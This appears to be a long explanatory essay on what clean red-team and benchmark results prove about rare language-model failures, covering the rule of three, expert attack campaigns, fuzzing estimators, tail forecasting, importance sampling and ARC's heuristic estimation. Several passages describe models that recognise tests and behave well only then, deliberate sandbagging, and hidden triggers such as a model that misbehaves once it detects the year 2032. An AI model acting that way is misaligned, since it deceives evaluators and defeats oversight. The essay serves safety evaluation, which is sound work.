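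Choosing between the rows requires knowledge of the conjecture. For Goldbach, under the random model of the primes, counterexamples are concentrated among small numbers even more strongly than in the bottom row. For li(x), a reversal is about equally likely at each number of digits, with a chance of roughly one in 500, so checking up to 21 digits should change our confidence very little. Collatz is harder to place. Under the random model, loops that arise by chance would most likely be among small numbers, but the model doesn't cover exceptions with other causes.

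Prompts for a language model have no natural order of size, so neither of Baker's arguments carries over automatically. The 2007 objection would apply if all testers' prompts shared a feature that affects whether the model fails, and if testers had no practical way to write prompts without it. Length wouldn't meet the second condition. If testers sent only short messages while users held conversations over hundreds of turns, testers could hold long conversations too, whereas nobody can test a typical number. Baker's later reply would apply if testers' prompts were like the professional athletes, concentrated where failures are most likely, so that whatever makes the model fail on an untested prompt is also present in a prompt they tried. This is plausible when failures come from general weaknesses that testers know about and push to extremes. It isn't plausible when the failure depends on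 a trigger, a specific string or context that sets off behaviour the model otherwise doesn't show, because testing prompts without the trigger doesn't show how the model responds to a prompt that has it.

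## Random or fixed test prompts with zero failures

Prompts have no natural order of size, so people who test language models usually use a sample instead of checking every case up to a bound. If a tester draws n prompts at random from some distribution and the model handles all of them safely, that result limits how high the failure rate is likely to be.

### The rule of three

If the failure rate is p, a single trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is the solution of

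(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this shortcut to doctors in 1983 as the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or 12 in 100.

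AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes them all, the exact 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.574%, or about 1 in 174. The shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives 0.577%. The 95% means that a model with any failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every prompt. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that also depends on how plausible high rates were before the test.

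Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much prior beliefs can change the limit on a failure rate. In one of Hanley and Lippman-Hand's examples, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for medical imaging and none has a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and someone who expected the new one to be about as safe could reasonably arrive at a 95% limit of 0.11%. Even people with no prior opinion can get different limits, because statisticians have several standard ways to represent ignorance. With no failures in the data, these give limits from 1.8% down to almost zero.

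Even a large random test can easily miss very rare failures. Suppose a model fails on one request in 10 million, a rate of 10^−7. A test of 100,000 random requests has a 99% chance of finding no failures, yet a billion requests from users will produce about 100. By the rule of three, a test of that size with no failures only puts the rate below 3 in 100,000, which would allow 30,000 failures in a billion requests. Lowering that limit to 10^−7 would take 30 million trials with no failures.

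### How much evidence a clean benchmark provides

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should move someone who is choosing between two failure rates, one of them unacceptable and the other half as high. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

[(1 − higher rate) / (1 − lower rate)]^n.

Zero failures in 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only slightly, from 50% to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls to 7%.

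Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would pass every prompt. The last row below applies the same formula to a rate of 1 in 10 million.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
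| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to catch a failure that happens once in 100 requests, but a model that fails once in 10,000 would usually pass.

A clean result therefore stops being useful below a certain failure rate. Kaur's standard is that it should at least halve the odds on the higher rate. This takes 138 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, and 138,629 if it is 1 in 100,000. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, the cut-off is a rate of about 1 in 72,000. For failures rarer than that, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

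Halving the odds is a low standard for releasing a model. Kaur suggests basing the standard on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, the odds should fall by a factor of 100 before release. That takes 915 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1%, but 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000.

Comparing the failure rates of two models takes more prompts than putting an upper limit on the rate of one. A developer would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate. With AdvBench, the chance of detecting that change is only 22.6%.

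Kaur compares failure rates of 1% and 0.5% on 520 prompts and finds that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. At these rates both results favour the lower rate, so the comparison doesn't show that a clean result could outweigh a failure. A single failure favours the lower rate because we would expect about five failures at 1% and two or three at 0.5%. As Kaur acknowledges, if the lower rate is half the higher one, one failure in 520 counts against the model only when the higher rate is below about 0.27%.

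### The ceiling and the choice of rates

The cut-off of 1 in 72,000 depends partly on Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 prompts, which Kaur sets without estimating its cost. The cut-off falls in proportion as the ceiling rises, so with 10 million prompts it would be about 1 in 7 million. A test of that size would equal only 1% of the traffic of a model that answers a billion requests, so a large developer might well be able to afford it. Checking 10 million answers for subtle harm may be harder than generating them.

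The choice of rates to compare can matter more. Kaur compares a rate with half that rate because safety reports often claim an improvement of about that size. For the 520 clean prompts, comparing 0.1% with 0.05% gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. Someone who wants to know whether the rate is 1% or 0.1% gets a ratio of about 0.009 from the same prompts.

Changing the lower rate still leaves small tests as weak evidence against rare failures. Even if the alternative is a model that never fails, it takes about 69,000 clean prompts to halve the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Rarer failures require more prompts under any reasonable choice of rates, as long as the trials are independent draws.

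### Why an expert campaign counts as one trial

Expert attackers read each answer before deciding what to try next, so they may find a failure that random prompts would almost never trigger.

Kaur extends the formula to such campaigns by replacing the two failure rates with q₁, the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the ratio is 0.11. That is as much evidence as roughly 4,400 fixed prompts with no failures provide when the two failure rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

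An attack success rate alone is not enough to interpret a null result, even when the rate is high. If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, attackers break safe and unsafe models equally often, and a failed campaign is no evidence about which kind they faced. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than the single campaign above. These values are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, which is a model known to contain the failure. Measuring q₀ is harder still, because someone has to establish that a model is acceptable.

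The prompts within a campaign can't count as separate trials. If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each on the answers to the earlier ones, a mistaken idea early on can spoil all 100. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial must use a different person, or a new random seed for an automated attacker, and share no information with the first.

In the public bounty for Fable 5, participants made about 100,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. These attempts were not independent, because people learned from their own attempts and many of them probably tried similar things, so the rule of three's limit of 3 in 100,000 per attempt does not apply. The number of independent trials was closer to the number of people or teams who worked separately. A few campaigns give only a loose limit. If five independent campaigns all fail, the chance that a sixth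 would succeed could still be as high as 45%.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced the problem of rare failures long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that critical equipment in civil aircraft have fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

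By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an even stricter target, a 10^−9 chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

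Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the wait. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% to 0.08% of inputs over six fixes. On that trend, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw diminishing returns in real data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so each later fix takes longer to reach and removes less risk.

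Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running for another t hours without one. Laplace's rule of succession gives much the same answer for Goldbach's conjecture. To be 50% sure of a billion more hours without failure, an engineer with no other evidence would have to watch the system run perfectly for a billion hours. After a short test, nearly all of the engineer's confidence in such a long run would have to come from other evidence.

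Time limits tests of aircraft software more than tests of chatbots. A flight controller handles about ten inputs a second, so testers must run about 36,000 inputs to cover one hour of flight. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day could meet the same target after 1.32 years of testing, if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. Requests to a language model are also separate, and a developer can run many at once. Failure rates too low to measure in aircraft software may therefore be measurable for some kinds of model failure. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also check whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

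Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the question after nearly two decades of cheaper computing. Much larger tests had become feasible, but the doubt was now whether the equipment that runs the tests and judges the results can be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget, and this also applies to Kaur's 100,000 prompts.

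Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards can understate how often they fail together, because their failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written versions of a program that vote on each answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent failures would. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everyone.

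The same applies to a model protected by its own training and by a separate classifier. If each misses one dangerous request in 1,000, the pair will miss one in a million only if their mistakes are unrelated. If the same requests get past both, the pair could miss one in 1,000.

### Estimating what a longer search would find

A test record with no failures can contain more information than the number of passes. Fuzzing tests software with a program, called a fuzzer, that generates huge numbers of inputs and checks for crashes. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compares this to ecologists estimating how many species they have missed in a rainforest. Here a "species" is a distinct path that an input can take through the software.

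Böhme uses the Good–Turing estimator, which puts the chance that the next input will take a new path at

number of paths seen exactly once / number of inputs tested.

The idea is to treat each input in turn as if it had come last. It would then have been a discovery only if no other input had taken the same path, so the share of inputs with a unique path is a good estimate of the chance that the next input will be a discovery.

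In Böhme's example, the fuzzer AFL tested an image-processing library used in many web browsers. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 447 paths exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, the estimate had fallen to about 8 in 10 million, and AFL had found no crashes. Since a first crash would count as a new species, Böhme treats this estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause one.

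If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a tighter upper limit on the crash rate, about 2.4 in 100 million. Good–Turing adds an estimate of how much of the program's behaviour the search has not yet reached, which a researcher can use to decide whether to continue. In this case, another six days of fuzzing raised the estimated share of paths found from about 98% to 99.7%. AFL's inputs are not independent, because it favours inputs that lead to new paths, but Böhme found that the estimates still worked fairly well in tests on six programs.

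The estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, discusses John Rushby's objection that engineers can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour changes smoothly, whereas software can behave completely differently on two similar inputs. Böhme replies that the estimator doesn't assume smoothness, and that typical programs aren't built to hide a behaviour behind an extremely unlikely condition. Some programs come close, such as those that react in interesting ways only to files that begin with a particular code. A trigger in a language model could work similarly, and Böhme's reply would be much weaker if someone had planted the trigger deliberately.

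*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) is more pessimistic. It argues from the theory of computation that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited, and recommends working on fast repairs and resilient systems. This is compatible with Böhme's low estimates, because a particular fuzzer can have a tiny probability of hitting at least one vulnerability even when their number is unlimited. An attacker who chooses inputs differently can still find them.

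Red teams could apply the same method if they sorted a model's answers into kinds and counted the kinds that appeared only once. A record of passes and failures isn't detailed enough for this. Other methods estimate failure rates below 1/n from other measurements of the model's answers.

### Clustered and unrepresentative prompts

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but benchmarks often contain many versions of the same request. If a model handles one version safely, it will probably handle the others too, so each extra version adds little evidence. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the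 upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate.

Sampling several answers to one prompt has a similar effect. Kaur discusses an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and on one of the four prompts the model gave a harmful response about half the time. The card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users. If all 1,640 responses to the 328 prompts had been clean, they would still be less informative than clean responses to 1,640 different prompts.

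Even with independent prompts, the limit on the failure rate holds only for the distribution the prompts came from. AdvBench is a fixed list, so its limit of 1 in 174 applies to real use only if the list resembles a random sample of real requests. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about conventional software, noting that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another.

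Kaur measured the difference for AdvBench and HarmBench, another list of harmful requests, by comparing them with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. This is expected, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. A benchmark of harmful requests may be a harder test than ordinary use, in which case its limit on the failure rate is conservative for ordinary use. Comparing the benchmarks with prompts from real attackers is more important, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such prompts.

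Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that an attack success rate means little until researchers specify what counts as success, which harmful requests they care about and what the attacker can do. The rate also depends on the number of tries. If an attack works 1% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Researchers could therefore report either 1% or 63% for the same attack on the same model.

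### Failures that the grader misses

In large tests, a program or another language model usually judges the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that these judgments only approximate the real standard of success, often poorly.

If a grader catches only a fraction s of the failures, a clean result on n prompts limits the true failure rate to about 3/(s × n). For 520 prompts, a grader that catches half the failures doubles the limit from 0.6% to 1.2%. This assumes that the grader is equally likely to catch every kind of failure. If it can't detect one kind at all, no number of prompts will put a limit on the rate of that kind. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzing, where a tool that detects memory errors won't flag an input that gives an attacker extra privileges, even if the fuzzer generates one.

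Systematic errors in the grader become relatively more important as the number of tests grows. The small sample is a major source of doubt with 520 prompts, but with 10 million, grader errors could easily matter more than chance in the sampling.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave well in the test and differently in use. Suppose a model recognises 90% of test prompts as tests and always behaves safely when it does. Only the other 10% provide evidence about its behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test. If none of 520 prompts produces a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate in unsuspected use is therefore almost 6%, rather than 0.6%. If the model recognises every test prompt, the test puts no limit on that rate.

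Adding prompts may not help either. Kaur considers a model that detects it is being tested and then follows a single policy for the whole evaluation. All its answers then depend on one decision, so 100,000 prompts may provide little more evidence than one trial. A positive control doesn't solve this problem. If the control model fails to detect the test but the target does, the measured value of q₁ will be too high, and the null result will look stronger than it is.

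As evidence that the danger is real, Kaur cites *AI Sandbagging* (2025) by van der Weij and colleagues, who found that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations. The researchers had instructed or trained the models to do this, so their experiments don't measure how often models do it unprompted.

Testers could make a test harder for the model to recognize by drawing prompts from real traffic and running them under ordinary conditions. The sample would also be more like real use, although it would still leave out attacks that nobody has tried yet.

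## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

A model can pass every prompt in a test and still have come close to failing some of them. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt might get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. A tester who samples one answer per prompt and records only "pass" loses information about near-failures, as does someone who checks Goldbach's conjecture and records only "no exception".

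In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. They start from a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a randomly drawn answer to that prompt shows a given behaviour. If the behaviour is giving one exact answer, researchers can calculate this probability without sampling thousands of answers. The model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. A single run can therefore measure a probability as small as one in a billion.

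### Extending a line from the ten highest scores

Suppose a developer has measured the elicitation probability p of m prompts and wants to predict the highest p among n prompts, where n is much larger than m. Let Q(n) be the value of p that one in n prompts reaches or exceeds. The highest p among n random prompts should then be close to Q(n).

The method turns each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

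The score rises with p and can be any number, so a line drawn through scores never leads to a probability above 1. Let S(ψ) be the share of all prompts that score above ψ. The highest of the m scores gets an estimated share of 1/(m + 1), the second highest gets 2/(m + 1), and so on. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. Setting the share to 1/n gives −log n = aψ + b, so the score that one prompt in n reaches is

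ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

Undoing the first step turns this back into a probability, Q(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For a broad class of distributions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three standard shapes. One is the Gumbel distribution, for which S(ψ) = 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(ψ − μ)/β) and the constants μ and β set its position and spread. High in the tail, ε is tiny and S is almost exactly ε, so log S is almost exactly −(ψ − μ)/β, a straight line in ψ. The argument for the Gumbel shape over the other two is only an analogy with how a language model's errors shrink with more training, so the method is justified mostly by how well it works in practice.

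Here is a made-up example. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 (10^−4), the tenth highest is 1 in a million (10^−6), and the eight between them lie on the line. The tenth highest score marks roughly the level that one prompt in 100 reaches, and the highest marks the level that one in 1,000 reaches. Between those two points the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4. On a straight line of this kind, every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by the same 2/3:

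| One prompt in | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

A test that drew one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would have had at least a 99.8% chance of finding no harmful answers. Yet among 100,000 prompts, the worst is forecast to produce a harmful answer 1.7% of the time, and an attacker who sent that prompt 100 times would have an 81% chance of getting at least one.

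Small changes in the data can change the forecast a lot. If the highest measured probability had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the other points were again on the line, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 1.7% to 0.03%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another language model wrote 100,000 prompts, and the researchers measured the probability that each prompt would produce one specific harmful answer. They then split the prompts into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and checked forecasts made from the evaluation sets against the deployment sets.

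For comparison, they forecast with a log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error for the worst prompt, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts for the worst prompt that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for how often prompts exceed a set danger level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
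| Average error for the chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is, and the line makes fewer of them. But an average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The average error fell from 2.0 powers of ten with 100 evaluation prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

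Scoring one exact answer misses other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead drew 100 to 500 complete answers to each prompt and counted how many contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. That is encouraging, but the main advantage of the method is that it avoids drawing so many answers, and this version loses it.

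These deployment sets were all at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation sets. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and then serves a billion requests has to extrapolate across a factor of a million. The evaluation and deployment prompts also came from the same distribution, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers the way real attackers do.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. The behaviour they forecast was starting an answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts, only about eight times as many.

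They trace the error to three causes. Random variation in which prompts are included in the evaluation set usually makes the forecast too high, which fits with Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of their forecasts were too low. If the tail is curved rather than straight, the forecast can be too high or too low. And if deployment contains a kind of prompt that is too rare to appear in the evaluation set, the forecast tends to be too low, possibly by a lot. A better forecasting formula can't fix this last problem when the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones.

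Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, and train the model so that the forecast from the evaluation set fits the deployment set. For a model told to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. The training can only use prompts that somebody already has, so there is less reason to expect it to help with kinds of prompt missing even from the original set.

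### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

A tester can also search for failures deliberately and then correct the estimated failure rate for the effect of the search. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) defines low-probability estimation as the task of estimating how often a model's output has some yes-or-no property, given an exactly specified distribution of inputs, even when the property is too rare for random sampling to measure.

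Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, one in which failures are common, and gives each failure a weight:

estimated failure rate = average of (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) × (probability of the input under the real distribution / probability under the search distribution).

Suppose a model fails exactly when three particular words appear in three particular places, and each word independently appears in its place once in 1,000 inputs. The failure rate is then one in a billion. If the search makes each word appear half the time, one input in eight fails. To correct for making the words more common, each failure is given a weight of (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 in a billion. Since one input in eight fails, the average weight per input is one in a billion, which is the true failure rate. A few hundred inputs are enough to estimate it, whereas ordinary random sampling would take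 about a billion inputs to produce one failure.

The second approach, activation extrapolation, works without any observed failures. Activations are the numbers a network computes while producing its output. One version splits the final activations from each input into a part that favours the target output and a remainder, then combines each first part with every remainder. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million combinations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target output. The method assumes that the two parts are independent.

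Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on models with one, two and four layers. They estimated the probability that a model would output a particular token next, using tokens whose true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. To get the true probabilities, the researchers ran the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. An output with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times in that many inputs, so the "true" probabilities of the rarest outputs were rough estimates.

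The ranking depended on how the estimates were scored. Importance sampling returns an estimate of zero when its search finds no failures, and the scoring rule gives that estimate an infinite penalty. The original evaluation avoided this by first adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in real use. They propose a rule that stays finite at zero and can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. On the same benchmark, without the adjustment, the search methods often returned zero for the rarest outputs and lost their lead.

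Parulekar and Liu also tested a new estimator based on splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. It starts with a large set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target output, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. If one in ten survives each round and the target takes nine rounds to reach, the estimate is one in a billion. When the scoring rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting scored best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer one. When the rule penalized underestimates much more, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate, an error that a developer deciding whether to release a model may well prefer.

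Splitting also has an independence problem. It draws activations from a simplified distribution fitted to real ones, and the researchers traced some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit between that distribution and the real activations.

Later work moves from single tokens towards complete answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates a fixed prompt's elicitation probability by sampling answers from an unsafe version of the model, made by altering its activations, and reweighting them to reflect the original model's probabilities. This could provide the scores for Jones and colleagues' forecast without sampling hundreds of ordinary answers per prompt. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), Liu, Didier and colleagues sample only from the original model, but devote more of the sampling to partly written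 answers that look likely to end in the rare event. They report that this is more efficient than plain sampling on both small models and modern large ones.

A method that estimates the rate of a severe failure by causing it many times may also be dangerous, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out.

### Heuristic arguments for neural networks

Wu and Hilton's study came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wants to estimate failure rates by reasoning about a network's weights. ARC's approach builds on the way number theorists make estimates they can't prove.

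In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) describe the basic method, which is to estimate the probability that A and B are both true by multiplying their individual probabilities when nobody knows of a connection between them. The random model of the primes does this when it treats the primality of two numbers as unrelated. The estimate has to be revised if somebody notices a connection. In a sample from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, they judged that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than 75% of the problems, though they warn against taking this figure too seriously.

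They want an algorithm that does this systematically, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess. A proof checker gives no result until it has a complete proof, whereas a heuristic estimator would always give a number and revise it as new arguments came in. They list six properties it should have. For example, its estimate for a sum should equal the sum of its estimates for the terms, and repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

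A network's failure rate is a mathematical quantity too, once someone specifies the input distribution and what counts as a failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowing the network's structure could help estimate this rate. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million, and we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent. The catastrophe rate is then 10^−18. About 3 million samples are enough to estimate the three rates, while measuring the catastrophe rate directly would take around 10^18 samples.

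ARC wants estimates that follow from a network's structure alone, and applies this standard more strictly than most people would. Suppose a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A person who treats those inputs as a sample would estimate the average as 1. ARC's ideal estimator would count the 100 known outputs but keep an average of 0 for the rest, unless it was also given an explanation of why the network outputs 1. Frege objected to induction in arithmetic on much the same grounds. ARC hopes that whenever a pattern is too strong to be chance, a short explanation exists, and that an estimator given the explanation can do at least as well as sampling. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle, which remains a conjecture.

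So far, ARC has solved only much simpler cases. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a fixed function to the results. The weights are random, and the inputs follow a bell curve. The algorithm estimates the average of each layer's activations, how much they vary and how they vary together from the same statistics for the previous layer, without running inputs through the network.

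With 256 units per layer, the best versions of the algorithm were about 1,000 times as efficient as random sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient on networks with four. On networks with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than random sampling. In the rare-event test, the event was an output above 3. Using about as much computation as running the network on 5,695 random inputs, the algorithm estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%. A random sample of that size would contain no such event about 99% of the time.

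This is progress on estimating what nobody has seen, but random weights are the easy case. Training selects weights because they do something useful, which creates connections that a default assumption of independence leaves out. The algorithm also needs an exact formula for the input distribution, and nobody has one for what users type. ARC's post on the result, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, describes handling trained networks as essential for practical use. In 2025 ARC reported only partial progress on a network with a single trained layer. It has since opened a public contest on the random case, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

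### Failures with no near misses

The rule of three and Kaur's cut-off of about 1 in 72,000 both limit what a tester can learn from passes and failures alone. Jones and colleagues' forecast can estimate lower rates because it uses more information from each prompt, but those estimates depend on the line staying straight beyond the range anyone has measured. Passive testing can check that only with the larger sample the method was meant to avoid.

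A trigger, such as a particular phrase or date, can make the forecast wrong without showing up in the data. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If a trigger appears in one prompt in 10 million and always causes a failure, the made-up test of 1,000 prompts has a 99.99% chance of not containing it. The ten highest scores and the line through them would then stay the same. Extending that line would suggest that one prompt in 2.4 billion fails more than half the time, but the true figure is at least one in 10 million, or 240 times as many.

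Importance sampling can find a trigger if inputs that partly resemble it move the model closer to failure, because the search can then improve its guesses step by step. If only the complete trigger has any effect, the search has no feedback to guide its guesses. It will probably find no failures and estimate the failure rate as zero, which shows no more than any other failed search would.

Reasoning about the weights could in principle do better. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits with no visible pattern. Suppose a model fails only when those bits are all zero. Nobody knows a practical way to find such an input. But if the scrambled bits behave like independent coin flips, the failure rate on random inputs is 2^−256. By the same reasoning, Christiano and colleagues estimate a 63% chance that at least one 256-bit input gives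 all zeros. So a heuristic argument can estimate both the failure rate and the probability that a failure exists, even when no search is likely to find one.

The same reasoning can badly underestimate the catastrophe rate if it leaves out a trigger that makes the conditions hold together. In ARC's example of three conditions, suppose one input in a million contains a trigger that makes all three hold, and that they never hold otherwise. Each condition still holds for one input in a million, but the catastrophe rate is now one in a million instead of 10^−18, a trillion times higher. An explanation of the network would have to include the trigger to get this rate right. ARC hopes to build such explanations alongside training, as the network acquires its structure, but has not yet done so for a language model.

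Even an exact estimate applies only to the specified distribution of inputs. If no input in it suggests a date after 2031, the failure rate of Hilton's model on that distribution is zero, and a perfect estimator would return zero. To detect the problem, someone would have to include inputs that suggest later dates.

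## Tests on systems known to contain a rare failure

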